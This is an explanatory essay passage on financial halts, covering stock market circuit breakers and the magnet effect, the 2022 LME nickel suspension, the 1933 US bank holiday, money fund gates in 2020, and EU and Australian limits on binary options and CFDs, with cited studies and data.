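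The conflict may come partly from the methods. The Tokyo study compares shares that all trade under the same rule, so it mostly measures what a pause does once it starts. The American study makes a comparison with earlier years, so it also picks up changes in how people trade because they know a pause is possible. Pauses could help on both exchanges while they last and still do harm because traders expect them. The way an exchange collects orders and restarts trading may also matter. Neither study provides much evidence about a pause that covers the whole market, when buyers can't turn to other shares.

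### China's breaker lasted four trading days

After a stock market boom and crash in 2015, the China Securities Regulatory Commission introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies, fell 5% from the previous day's close, trading on the mainland's two stock exchanges stopped for 15 minutes. If it fell 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

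The index fell by 5% on Monday 4 January, the rule's first trading day. Trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, and seven minutes later the loss reached 7%, the second threshold. On Thursday the index passed both thresholds again, and the market closed half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that day and soon abolished it.

China's thresholds were almost the same as those American exchanges abandoned in 1998. When the American breaker closed the market in 1997, its two thresholds were equivalent to falls of about 4.5% and 7.1%. Chinese shares are also more volatile than American ones, so a 5% fall in China is less likely to mean that something has gone wrong.

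Investors had reasons besides the breaker to sell that week. The yuan was falling, a survey of manufacturers had been disappointing, and a six-month ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on Friday 8 January. Investors who expected those shareholders to sell had reason to sell first. On Monday 11 January, with the breaker gone, the CSI 300 again fell by about 5%, but the fall did not reach 7%. This is what we would expect if the breaker had made the earlier falls worse, though one day is weak evidence.

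In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues examined the halts on both days and judged them a failure. They also studied how the effects spread between A-shares, which trade in yuan, and B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. But two days in the same week are too little evidence to show whether the breaker accelerated the selling or only interrupted it.

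### How a threshold could pull prices towards it

Traders have long suspected that a circuit breaker can attract the price to its threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) offered an early theory, in which people who have to trade that day bring their orders forward if they fear a halt, and their early orders move the price further. A visible threshold could cause a similar anticipatory rush out of a money market fund if the fund may block withdrawals once its cash runs low.

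The best-known model of the effect is in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024). In a simpler version from 2017, two investors trade one share and a safe bond. The share pays a single dividend at the end of the day, and news about that dividend arrives continuously. The investors knowingly disagree about the dividend's growth. One has correct expectations, while the other overreacts, becoming too hopeful after good news and too gloomy after bad news.

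Each of the two investors wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at the end of the day. Because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, neither will accept any risk of losing everything.

While the market is open, the more optimistic of the two borrows from the other to buy extra shares. The price then reflects both opinions, weighted by wealth. Write *S₁* for the price if everyone shared the first investor's beliefs, *S₂* for the price if everyone shared the second's, and *w₁* and *w₂* for their shares of total wealth. Without a breaker, the price *S* satisfies:

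*1/S = w₁/S₁ + w₂/S₂*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimist's beliefs imply a price of $100, the pessimist's imply $90, and the optimist owns 90% of the wealth. The price is then about $99.

A circuit breaker would close this market for the rest of the day if the price fell by a set percentage. An optimist who has borrowed to buy shares could not sell them after the closure, however bad the news got, and could end the day owing more than the shares are worth. The optimist therefore has to sell shares to repay the whole loan before the market closes. The only buyer is the pessimist, who will take them only at $90. The closure lowers the price by about $9, even though nothing about the company has changed.

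Both investors anticipate this, so the price starts to fall before the market closes. As the price nears the threshold, the optimist cuts borrowing in case trading halts. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price by reducing the expected dividend and by making a halt more likely, which leads the optimist to sell. The second effect gets stronger closer to the threshold, which is why the breaker raises volatility.

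Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as how much a circuit breaker raises the probability that the price reaches the threshold within a given time. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and grows as the price approaches. It disappears when the price is very close, since the price would probably have reached the threshold anyway. A regulator who chooses a threshold using data from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often the price will reach it.

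In the model, the effect is stronger when pessimists own little. If the two investors in the example had equal wealth, the price without a breaker would already be about $95, and closure would lower it by only $5 more. When optimists hold nearly all the wealth, the price has further to fall once they have to stop borrowing.

Even in this model, circuit breakers have some benefit. They make very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest price less likely, because trading stops before such gaps can develop, though moderate gaps become more common.

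The main objection to the 2017 version is that it leaves out most of the problems breakers exist to solve. In it, nobody panics, lacks information or suffers a computer failure, so a breaker can do little except obstruct trading. In the published version, a breaker can raise or lower overall welfare. It tends to do more good if people trade mainly on mistaken beliefs, and more harm if they trade mainly to share risks.

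The length of the closure matters too. The model's investors cannot trade again that day, whereas an American investor facing a 7% fall expects to wait only 15 minutes. The mechanism fits China better because the second threshold there was only two percentage points below the first. Anyone still holding positions bought with borrowed money when trading resumed had good reason to fear being locked in until the next morning.

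### Is there a magnet effect in practice?

According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen and his co-authors tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 by measuring how far the market was from its nearest threshold. As the market approached the threshold, trading volume rose, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. The pattern matches the model, and the test has the advantage of not depending on the few days with an actual halt. But big falls make traders nervous even where there is no breaker, and it is hard to separate that nervousness from fear of a halt.

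Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges studied the American halts of March 2020 and found evidence against a magnet effect, and less selling pressure after the halts. The federation represents the companies that operate circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the answer, though that doesn't make the data wrong. March 2020 is also a difficult test because three of the four halts came within minutes of the market's opening, after most of the bad news had arrived overnight, which left investors little time to react to an approaching threshold.

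Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found mixed effects from the same halts. Volatility and spreads rose just after trading resumed, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, which is roughly what a pause is meant to achieve. They concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

Results from other countries don't clearly support either side. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, looked at nine circuit-breaker events in six countries that March. Prices accelerated as they approached the threshold, as a magnet effect would predict. But trading volume fell in most of the events, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to sell. Prices can also accelerate because buyers withdraw.

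A related rule, the daily price limit, lets trading continue but forbids trades outside a set range. For most Chinese shares, the range has been 10% either side of the previous close. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues that these limits calm trading. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, found that large investors deliberately pushed shares up to the limit, then sold them at a profit the next day. This magnet effect has a different cause from the one in the circuit-breaker model, which predicts that only a limit on falls attracts the price, and that a limit on rises makes the price less likely to reach that limit.

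A magnet effect seems plausible when a tight threshold triggers a long closure, and less so when a wide threshold triggers a short one. That at least fits the failures of 1997 and 2016 and the milder experience of 2020.

Researchers have proposed two main improvements. One is to set thresholds according to how volatile a market normally is, which would have given China a wider range than the United States. The other is to stop relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* presents a theoretical model in which halting at a set level of volatility instead of a set price weakens the magnet effect. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts of March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have coped without them.

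There are still good reasons to keep fixed thresholds. Everyone can see when one has been reached, and nobody has to make a difficult judgement during a crisis. The London Metal Exchange relied more on judgement in 2022, with poor results.

### The nickel market, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is one of the world's largest markets for metals. Its main nickel contract is an agreement to buy or sell the metal in three months' time. Producers use it to fix a price for nickel they have yet to deliver, and suppliers around the world refer to LME prices in their contracts.

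Traders on the exchange have to cover their losses in cash as prices move, and a demand for this cash is called a margin call. Suppose a producer has agreed to sell 1,000 tonnes of nickel at $30,000 a tonne. If the price rises to $80,000, the contract shows a loss of $50 million. The producer's nickel is also worth more, but the clearing house, which guarantees the exchange's trades, requires the cash immediately. A producer without enough cash may have to buy contracts to close its position, which pushes the price up again in what is called a short squeeze.

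Nickel prices were already rising after Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine. Many traders also knew or suspected that the Chinese steel and nickel company Tsingshan had a huge position that would lose money if prices rose. Most of it was in private, off-exchange deals with banks. The LME couldn't see such positions at the time, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later found that their interaction with the exchange's own market was the largest cause of the price swings.

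The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) records what happened next, in London time.

| Time | Nickel price per tonne | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March, 1:00 am | Just under $30,000 | Trading opens |
| 7 March, 1:14 pm | $46,850 | Executives discuss a halt that day and decide to wait |
| 7 March, 6:59 pm | $50,300 | Trading closes for the night |
| 8 March, 4:49 am | $60,000 | Staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands |
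| 8 March, 5:44 am | $70,000 | Trading continues without automatic controls |
| 8 March, 6:08 am | $101,365 | Executives are now discussing the price |
| 8 March, 6:33 am | $80,010 | The price falls back |
| 8 March, 8:15 am | | The LME suspends nickel trading |

The LME had automatic price bands that rejected orders too far from a reference price, and European rules required a control of this kind. But the exchange had come to treat the bands mainly as protection against typing errors and faulty trading programs. When the bands blocked orders that people meant to place, staff widened them or switched them off.

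On 7 March the wider of the two bands for nickel blocked trades, which had not happened before in any metal. Staff in Hong Kong widened it from $2,350 to $6,000. The following night traders complained to them that the system was still rejecting orders, and at 4:49 am the staff turned the bands off. Only one or two people normally monitored trading overnight. Nobody had trained them to treat an extreme price as an emergency in itself, or told them that executives were already worried about further rises.

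Only senior managers in London could suspend the market, and they were off duty. The automatic emails about price rises went to mailboxes that nobody monitored at night. A board member happened to wake at about 5:30 and saw the price on his phone. Senior managers were discussing it by 6:07, and at around 7:30 they decided to suspend the market. They didn't learn until about the next day that the price bands had been off.

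The executives also had an earlier chance to act. On 7 March, with nickel up by more than half in a day, they considered a price cap or a suspension but decided that the market was not yet disorderly. They may have had good reason to hesitate, since a genuine shortage can also raise prices, and a needless halt would have stopped companies from managing their risks. But none of them asked how the price could have risen so quickly if the bands were working. The FCA found that the later surge was faster than the bands' original design would have allowed.

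### Cancelling a day's trades

The LME kept nickel trading closed for eight days. It also cancelled every nickel trade since midnight on 8 March, about $12 billion worth. The cancellation damaged trust far more than the suspension did, because it took profits from people who had traded within the rules, such as those who had sold at $80,000 and correctly bet that the price would fall.

The LME argued that a suspension alone came too late. A halt stops new trades but leaves the last price in place, and the clearing house would have had to base its margin calls on it. At $80,000 a tonne, according to the FCA, the calls would have totalled about $20 billion and would probably have caused several of the exchange's member firms to default. Members had already struggled that Monday to meet a record call of $5.1 billion, and some had paid late. When a member defaults, the clearing house takes over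 its positions, and losses can spread to other members. Cancelling the trades allowed the exchange to return to Monday's closing price of about $48,000.

This is a strong argument for drastic action on the morning of 8 March, but a weaker one for cancelling trades back to midnight. The price was still far below its peak in the first hours of the day, and nobody had told traders then that their deals might be cancelled. After the crash of May 2010, American exchanges had also cancelled trades, but only those at prices at least 60% away from earlier ones. The LME treated the entire session as disorderly, which was simpler but meant cancelling many trades at less extreme prices.

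Two American trading firms sued the LME, arguing among other things that it had exceeded its powers. The hedge fund Elliott sought about $456 million and Jane Street about $15 million. The High Court dismissed their claims, according to Macfarlanes' *FCA Fines London Metal Exchange in First Enforcement Action against RIE*, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The courts ruled on whether the LME had acted lawfully, which is an easier test to pass than whether it had chosen the least harmful remedy.

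In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, the regulator's first penalty against a UK exchange. The fine would have been £13.2 million, but the LME accepted the FCA's findings and settled early. It covered the LME's conduct up to 8:15 am on 8 March 2022, when the suspension began, so it penalised the exchange for letting the price get out of control, not for cancelling trades. According to the FCA, the LME was partly responsible for the risk of defaults that it cancelled trades to avoid.

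### Did traders come back?

Trading resumed on 16 March 2022 with a daily price limit of 5%. The price immediately dropped to the limit, and a technical fault let some trades through below it, so the exchange halted trading again. It widened the limit over the following days until buyers and sellers could agree on a price. Nickel did not trade during Asian hours until March 2023, a year after the suspension.

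Nickel volumes on the LME fell sharply in 2022 and later recovered strongly. Lost trust in the exchange can explain only part of the fall, because the exchange was also open for fewer hours, trading required more cash up front, and very volatile prices had already driven some firms away. By the time volumes recovered, the LME had introduced daily price limits and required weekly reports of large private positions, which gave traders some reason to trust it again. But companies that sell nickel at LME prices have few other places to hedge. The Shanghai Futures Exchange also trades nickel, but in yuan and with different contract terms, so some traders may have returned to London because they lacked a good alternative.

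## Halting withdrawals: the 1933 bank holiday and the money fund gates of 2020

A halt on withdrawals goes further than a trading halt, because it keeps people from their own money. Governments have used such halts to stop runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw before a bank's cash is gone. The American bank holiday of March 1933 ended a run. A later American rule that let money market funds block withdrawals probably made a run worse in March 2020, although no fund blocked any.

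### Why depositors run

An invented example shows how a run can break a sound bank. The bank owes 100 depositors $1,000 each. It holds $20,000 in cash and has lent out the other $80,000. Borrowers will repay the loans in full over several years, but a buyer today would pay only half their value, so the bank can raise only $60,000 quickly. If all the depositors withdraw at once, the first 60 are repaid in full and the other 40 get nothing.

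Depositors can safely keep their money in a bank if they expect others to do the same, but if they expect a rush to withdraw, they do best to withdraw first, even if they know the bank's loans are good. Diamond and Dybvig set out this logic in 1983, and Goldstein and Pauzner later showed how public news can set off a run by giving everyone the same cue.

A full guarantee removes the advantage of withdrawing first, since the last person in the queue also gets paid. Closing the bank only suspends withdrawals, so the queue can form again when the bank reopens. People who expect a closure may also rush to withdraw before it happens.

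### How state closures spread the panic

Thousands of American banks had failed in the three years before 1933, and there was no federal deposit insurance. On 14 February the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to prevent the failure of one, the Union Guardian Trust Company of Detroit. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that the closure set off the panic it was supposed to prevent. It confirmed people's fears that the banks were unsafe, and depositors in other states wondered whether their banks would be closed next.

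The governors of Ohio and Indiana saw the danger and publicly denied that they would declare a bank holiday. Indiana's legislature then let banks limit withdrawals to 0.1%, which had nearly the same effect as a holiday. Maryland closed its banks on 25 February. By 4 March every state had closed banks or restricted withdrawals.

| Date (1933) | Cash held by the public, $bn | Events in the preceding week |
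|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 5.47 | |
| 15 February | 5.56 | Michigan closes its banks |
| 22 February | 5.70 | |
| 1 March | 6.43 | Maryland closes its banks |
| 8 March | 7.25 | Restrictions reach every state; the national closure begins |
| 15 March | 6.98 | Banks start to reopen |
| 22 March | 6.32 | |
| 29 March | 6.07 | |

The rush started slowly. Cash holdings grew by $0.14 billion in the week after Michigan's closure, then by $0.73 billion and $0.82 billion as closures spread. This fits historian Robert Fuller's account, described by the Cato Institute, in which ordinary depositors did not panic until state governments everywhere were closing banks or limiting withdrawals.

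But many people also withdrew because they expected the new president, Franklin Roosevelt, to devalue the dollar, and wanted gold before he did. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to hold gold worth 40% of the notes it issued, and by 3 March its reserve had fallen to 24%. The state closures were probably a major cause of the rush, but it is hard to say how much of it they caused.

### The national closure, day by day

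Herbert Hoover, the outgoing president, would not close the banks nationally without Roosevelt's public support, and Roosevelt did not give it. In the early hours of Saturday 4 March, inauguration day, Treasury officials persuaded the governors of New York and Illinois to close the banks in their states. At 1 am on Monday 6 March, Roosevelt suspended all banking transactions nationwide for four days. He relied on a First World War law that Hoover had doubted would stand up in court.

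With every bank shut, people who feared the next closure could not move their money to another state. Although there was surprisingly little panic, the order stopped payments as well as withdrawals. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* describes workers who struggled to cash their pay cheques and shops that sold on credit. Twenty-eight people at a Bronx traffic court spent a day in jail because they didn't want to part with $2 to $5 in cash.

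On Wednesday 8 March the Federal Reserve announced that it would publish the names of people who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and not returned it. Gold started to come back while the banks were still closed.

Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on Thursday 9 March, and Roosevelt signed it within nine hours of its introduction. The act approved the closure retroactively and let the government decide which banks could reopen. It also allowed the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lender, to put capital into weak banks. It let the Federal Reserve issue new notes against a bank's ordinary assets, so that a bank with good loans but little cash could borrow enough to pay its depositors. Roosevelt extended the closure that night.

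Officials then had a few days to sort the banks into three classes. Class A banks could reopen at once, class B banks needed restrictions or new capital, and class C banks would stay shut unless reorganised. Federal officials handled nearly 7,000 banks and left about 11,000 others to the states.

Dighe's *Saving Private Capitalism* shows that the review of banks before they reopened was very thin. Officials worked mostly from old examination reports. In Philadelphia, the head of the regional Federal Reserve Bank had 800 reports to read over a weekend. Instead, he and the president of a large local bank listed the banks they both thought were sound. The head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank opposed reopening Bank of America, which had a million depositors. When the Treasury secretary asked whether he would take responsibility for keeping it closed, he said no, so the bank reopened.

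Which banks counted as "sound" also depended on the new law. Francis Awalt, the acting regulator of national banks, told the Senate that 2,600 banks could open without the law and 5,000 with it. Nearly half of the 5,000 could therefore open only because the Federal Reserve would lend to them.

On Sunday 12 March, about 60 million people listened to Roosevelt explain the plan on the radio. He promised that only sound banks would reopen and that they would have enough new currency to meet withdrawals. He said it was "safer to keep your money in a reopened bank than under the mattress", and that a bank that opened later in the week would be just as sound as one that opened on Monday.

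Approved banks reopened on Monday in the 12 cities with a Federal Reserve Bank, on Tuesday in about 250 other large banking centres, and from Wednesday everywhere else. Reopening in stages gave officials more time to finish the review, and a good first day could reassure depositors whose banks had yet to open.

### What brought the money back

Depositors queued on Monday to pay money in. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn in the four weeks to 8 March. When the stock market reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was 15.34% higher than at its last close, on 3 March.

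Silber checked whether such a rise was unusual for a market that had been shut for so long. Since Roosevelt's election, the standard deviation of the Dow's daily moves had been 2.48%, which implies a standard deviation of about 7% over the eight trading days between the two dates. The rise was about twice that, and narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. Three other share indices gave somewhat stronger results.

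Silber thinks the bank holiday worked mainly because the government implicitly guaranteed deposits. The Federal Reserve could now lend a reopened bank enough to pay every depositor, but the regional Reserve Banks might have refused if they feared losses. On 11 March, Roosevelt therefore promised them in a Treasury telegram that he would ask Congress to cover any losses on these loans. The public didn't know about the telegram, but a *New York Times* headline that day read "Deposit Guarantee Seen in Bank Law". Silber accepts that most Americans never saw the headline. He thinks the act convinced bankers and the press, while Roosevelt himself reassured the rest of the public.

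He gives little credit to the inspections, because only "the financially naive" would have believed that officials could examine thousands of banks in a week. Dighe replies that the public may well have been naive. Even the *Wall Street Journal* did not question the inspections.

*Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) provides the best evidence that depositors paid attention to the sorting, using balance sheets collected for all the country's commercial banks. Of the 16,790 banks in business when the closure began, 11,793 had fully reopened by the end of March. By July these early banks had grown about 15% more than those that fully reopened between April and June. Among banks with similar published finances, the late ones lost more deposits, and the safest-looking late banks did worse than the riskiest-looking early ones. Depositors evidently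 didn't believe Roosevelt's assurance that a bank that reopened late was just as sound.

The gap in size lasted until at least 1940. Jaremski and colleagues take this as evidence that the order of reopening restored confidence more than the promise of support did, since a guarantee should have let the late banks catch up quickly. But a depositor who had moved to an open bank had little reason to move back, guarantee or not. Regulators may also have known things that the balance sheets didn't show. Harriman National Bank in New York had a balance sheet that looked strong, but officials kept it shut, and a court later convicted its president of fraud. The order of reopening explains well which banks got the money, but the guarantee seems to better explain why people stopped hoarding it.

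Other historians emphasise gold. Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?*, sees the crisis mainly as a run on the dollar, which ended when the government stopped people from withdrawing gold. According to Dighe, more than half the money that returned in March was gold, whose owners faced bad publicity, and perhaps worse, if they kept it. This pressure could explain why the gold came back, but hardly why the paper money did.

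Temin and Wigmore go further and credit the economic recovery to devaluation, because share prices rose as the dollar fell during 1933. Devaluation could have caused the recovery even if the bank holiday ended the run. Silber also points out that they overlooked the stock market's jump on 15 March.

The closure covered every bank, so there is no comparison group that could settle the question. The state closures do at least show that shutting banks without a credible plan to reopen them could make matters worse. A guarantee might also have worked without a national closure. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, the federal government promised to repay all their depositors in full while other banks stayed open.

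The holiday caused harm beyond a week without payments. On 12 April, 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion of deposits were still closed, and many small towns had no bank for months. Officials were also too generous in judging some banks sound. That September the head of the RFC told a meeting of bankers that half the banks represented in the room were insolvent. The RFC eventually put $1.17 billion into 6,105 banks, so some that officials had called sound became so only with public money. Still, Jaremski and colleagues found that counties whose banks reopened late recovered no more slowly than others, perhaps because federal agencies lent to businesses that could not get bank loans.

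### A rule that announced when the exit might close

A money market fund collects cash from investors and buys short-term debt. Investors can normally redeem their shares any day, so many companies treat the funds like bank accounts. Like banks, prime funds, which mostly buy debt issued by companies and banks, are vulnerable because they promise cash on demand but hold assets that are hard to sell in a crisis. Investors ran on prime funds in 2008 after one lost money on Lehman Brothers' debt.

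In 2014 the SEC voted three to two for a rule on withdrawals from money funds, which took effect in 2016. If a fund's weekly liquid assets (cash and whatever would turn into cash within a week) fell below 30% of its total assets, its board could charge investors up to 2% to withdraw, or block withdrawals (a "gate") for up to 10 business days in any 90-day period. Funds also had to publish the percentage of their assets that was liquid every day.

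The SEC hoped that a gate would give investors time to calm down. Kara Stein, a commissioner, warned that investors would instead rush to withdraw their money before a fund imposed a gate, and that one fund's gate could frighten investors in other funds.

Suppose a fund has $100 million in assets, of which $40 million is liquid, and pays withdrawals from the liquid part. After investors withdraw about $14 million, the fund has $26 million of liquid assets out of $86 million and has reached the 30% threshold. If it starts with $35 million of liquid assets, it reaches the threshold after withdrawals of about $7 million. A company that needs its cash for wages next week has good reason to withdraw before other investors push the fund below the threshold. Publishing the threshold could therefore speed up withdrawals as a fund approaches it, much as a circuit breaker may speed up a price fall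 as the price nears the trigger.

### The run of March 2020

Institutional prime funds, whose investors are mostly companies and other organisations, lost about 30% of their assets between 9 and 20 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Much of the money moved to funds that hold government debt.

In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether the rule had made this run worse. They compared daily flows at these funds during the two weeks of the run with flows over the previous month. For each day, they used the fund's liquid share from two days earlier, the latest figure investors could see, and adjusted for the fund's size, fees, returns and holdings.

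In normal weeks, a fund's liquid share had no detectable effect on withdrawals. During the run, a fund with a liquid share 6.5 percentage points lower (one standard deviation) lost about an extra 0.9% of its assets each day, roughly a third of the average daily outflow. Withdrawals were also more sensitive to liquidity near the gate threshold. Among funds with a liquid share below 40%, the same difference was associated with an extra outflow of about 2% of assets a day, a third more than among funds above 50%.

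Li and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence against the explanation that investors were running from illiquid funds and would have done so without any rule about gates. First, withdrawals were not predicted by a fund's daily liquid assets, which can turn into cash within a day. Funds published this figure too, and it ought to matter more to a frightened investor, but it had no bearing on gates. Second, in the 2008 run, before the rule existed, withdrawals depended much less on weekly liquid assets and did not speed up near 30%.

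Funds did not have to publish these figures in 2008, which weakens the comparison. Investors may have ignored the 30% level then partly because they couldn't see how close a fund was to it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that daily disclosure may have strengthened the effect of the gates. This makes it harder to blame the gates alone, but combining a published figure with a fixed threshold still looks harmful.

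The gate rule more likely worsened the March 2020 run than started it, particularly at funds near the threshold for imposing gates. Investors also withdrew about 30% of the assets in institutional prime funds in 2008, when there were no gates, and they withdrew only about 11% from retail prime funds in March 2020 under the same rule.

The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) reports that the threshold also gave fund managers a reason to hold on to their liquid assets, which were their emergency reserve, instead of using them to pay investors. Some sold longer-term debt into a market that had almost stopped working.

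Only one fund fell below 30%, to 27%. It imposed no gate or fee, but investors kept leaving, and in July it decided to close.

The run ended after the Federal Reserve started lending to banks on 23 March so that they could buy the funds' assets. Over the next two weeks, daily flows at institutional prime funds improved by about 1.5 percentage points. Similar dollar funds based abroad, which could not use the programme, recovered more slowly. This suggests that the lending helped beyond the general improvement in markets.

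### Why one halt calmed a run and the other fed it

When the 1933 closure ended, people learned both when they could withdraw their money and why they could now trust the bank. A licence to reopen meant that officials had looked at the bank, however hastily, and that the Federal Reserve would support it. A money fund had to lift its gate after 10 business days, or sooner if the liquid share of its assets returned to 30%. Investors could infer little from this about the value of the fund's other assets, and nobody promised to cover a loss.

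The 1933 closure also covered every bank, whereas a gate would have closed one fund and left others open. Michigan's closure was more like a gate because it left banks in other states open, and it affected those states in the way Stein feared a gate would affect other funds.

Surprise probably mattered less. By early March 1933 many depositors must have expected more closures, and the public's cash holdings rose fastest in the week the national closure began. But depositors had no published measure of how close their own bank was to closing.

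In both crises the Federal Reserve provided a way to get cash for assets that nobody would buy. In 2020 it did so without closing anything, which suggests that a halt is useful mainly when support isn't ready yet. The Federal Reserve announced its lending on 18 March 2020 but didn't start it until five days later, and institutional prime funds lost another 11% of their assets in between. Briefly closing every fund might have prevented those withdrawals, but only if investors hadn't expected it.

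In July 2023, the SEC abolished the gates and stopped tying fees to the 30% threshold for weekly liquid assets. It concluded that the threshold had encouraged investors to run and managers to hoard liquid assets, without the calming effect it had hoped for. It also raised the minimum share of a fund's assets that must be in weekly liquid assets when the fund buys new investments, from 30% to 50%.

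Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee on days when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets, unless the cost of meeting those withdrawals is trivial (SEC press release, 2023). Investors may still try to leave the day before a rush, but they can't easily predict which day will pass 5%. If they guess wrong, they pay a fee but can still withdraw their money. Funds that are permanently liquidating can still block withdrawals, according to Mondaq.

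## Bans on high-risk trading products for the public

Regulators also halt financial products in calm markets, because ordinary customers lose money on them. In 2018 the European Union banned the sale of binary options to the public and limited the risks people could take with contracts for difference (CFDs). Australia imposed similar limits on CFDs in 2021. Neither halt was abrupt, since sellers had months to prepare, but Australia's regulator collected unusually detailed data on what customers did next. Losses among ordinary customers fell sharply, though part of the fall came from sellers moving customers outside the scope of the rules.

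### How the products work, and why most customers lose

A binary option is a bet on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the gold price will be higher in five minutes. Suppose a customer stakes $100, gains $80 if right and loses the $100 if wrong. A customer with an even chance of being right loses an average of $10 a bet, and is almost certain to lose money by continuing to bet. To break even, the customer has to be right about 56% of the time.

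A CFD pays the customer the change in an asset's price between opening and closing the contract. If the price moves against the customer, the customer pays the seller. The customer puts down only a small deposit, called margin. *Extension of the CFD product intervention order* (2021), a consultation paper by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), gives an example in which $500 of margin buys exposure to $10,000 of gold, or 20:1 leverage. A 5% fall in the gold price then wipes out the deposit. Before the leverage limits, Australian sellers typically offered 500:1 on major currency pairs, so a 0.2% move against the customer would wipe out the deposit.

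Leverage magnifies costs too, because customers pay the bid-ask spread and overnight interest on the whole exposure. A cost of 0.01% of the exposure equals 5% of the margin at 500:1 leverage and 0.3% at 30:1. Sellers also close positions automatically when the margin runs low, which makes a temporary loss permanent. People who trade more pay these costs more often. ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) reports that in the year to June 2024, 64% of the Australian retail clients with the fewest positions lost money after fees, compared with 76% of those with the most.

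### The European and Australian rules

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) may temporarily restrict a product that threatens investors if neither existing law nor national regulators have dealt with the threat. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can act when it finds that a product causes significant detriment to retail clients, but it needs a minister's approval to extend an order.

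| | EU binary options ban | EU limits on CFDs | Australian limits on CFDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Article 40, Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation | The same | Product intervention power, Corporations Act |
| Proposals public | 18 January 2018 | 18 January 2018 | 22 August 2019 |
| Final rules | 1 June 2018 | 1 June 2018 | 22 October 2020 |
| Start | 2 July 2018 | 1 August 2018 | 29 March 2021 |
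| First term | 3 months | 3 months | About 14 months |
| Renewal | Every 3 months until July 2019 | Every 3 months until 31 July 2019 | In 2022, to 23 May 2027 |

The European proposals drew almost 18,500 responses. Higgs and Collins (2018) suspected in *First use of ESMA temporary product intervention measures* that the consultation was a formality. ESMA (2019) explained that the CFD limits lapsed because most national regulators had by then adopted permanent rules that were at least as strict.

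The limits are nearly identical. Retail customers can use leverage of at most 30:1 on major currency pairs, falling to 2:1 on cryptocurrencies. Sellers must start closing positions when an account falls to half the required margin. Customers cannot lose more than the money in their account, and sellers may not offer them bonuses for trading. The European rules (ESMA, 2018) also require each seller to publish the percentage of its retail accounts that lose money.

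### What happened to losses

The early European evidence is thin. *European Securities and Markets Authority Decision (EU) 2018/1636 of 23 October 2018* (2018) compared the first month of the CFD limits with August 2017. National regulators reported fewer accounts, less trading and fewer forced closures. The share of profitable accounts fell slightly, which ESMA attributed mainly to the cryptocurrency boom of the previous summer.

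Australia's evidence is much better. ASIC obtained data from 59 sellers for the year before the limits and the three months after. The figures below, in Australian dollars, cover retail clients only.

| | Average quarter, year before | First three months |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of losing accounts | $756m | $177m |
| Profits of winning accounts | $385m | $155m |
| Net loss | $372m | $22m |
| Accounts losing money | 64% | 50% |
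| Accounts with a forced closure | 117,445 | 17,605 |

The gross losses of losing accounts are better evidence of the limits' effect than net losses, ASIC's headline figure. Gross losses were at least $592 million in each of the four quarters before the limits, so the fall to $177 million is hard to put down to ordinary variation. Net losses averaged $33 million a quarter over the first six months, a drop of 91% (Bragg, 2022, *ASIC extends CFD product intervention order*). They are unreliable because they are the difference between two large amounts that both move with the market, and they had already fallen from $594 million in April to June 2020 to $88 million in October to December, before the limits began.

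ASIC also used difference-in-differences, comparing retail clients with wholesale clients (professional or wealthy customers whom the limits do not cover). Forced closures and the share of losing accounts fell among retail clients relative to wholesale ones. But sellers were moving retail clients into the wholesale group. If the heaviest traders moved, the retail figures would improve even if nobody traded more safely.

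Heimer and Simsek's *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* provides a cleaner comparison, between American retail currency traders subject to a 2010 leverage cap and European traders, who could still use higher leverage at the time. The data included trades from a social network for currency traders. After the cap, the Americans traded less, and those who had used the most leverage lost less. Americans couldn't switch to the comparison group by filling in a form, so the result is stronger evidence that leverage limits themselves reduce losses.

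Australia's later figures are less favourable than its early ones. In the year to June 2024, 68% of retail clients lost money. In 2017 the share was 63% for currency CFDs and 72% for other kinds, so the limits don't seem to have improved a customer's odds over a full year. Losing clients lost $458 million and winning clients made $172 million, for a net loss of about $71 million a quarter, which is still 81% below the quarterly average before the limits.

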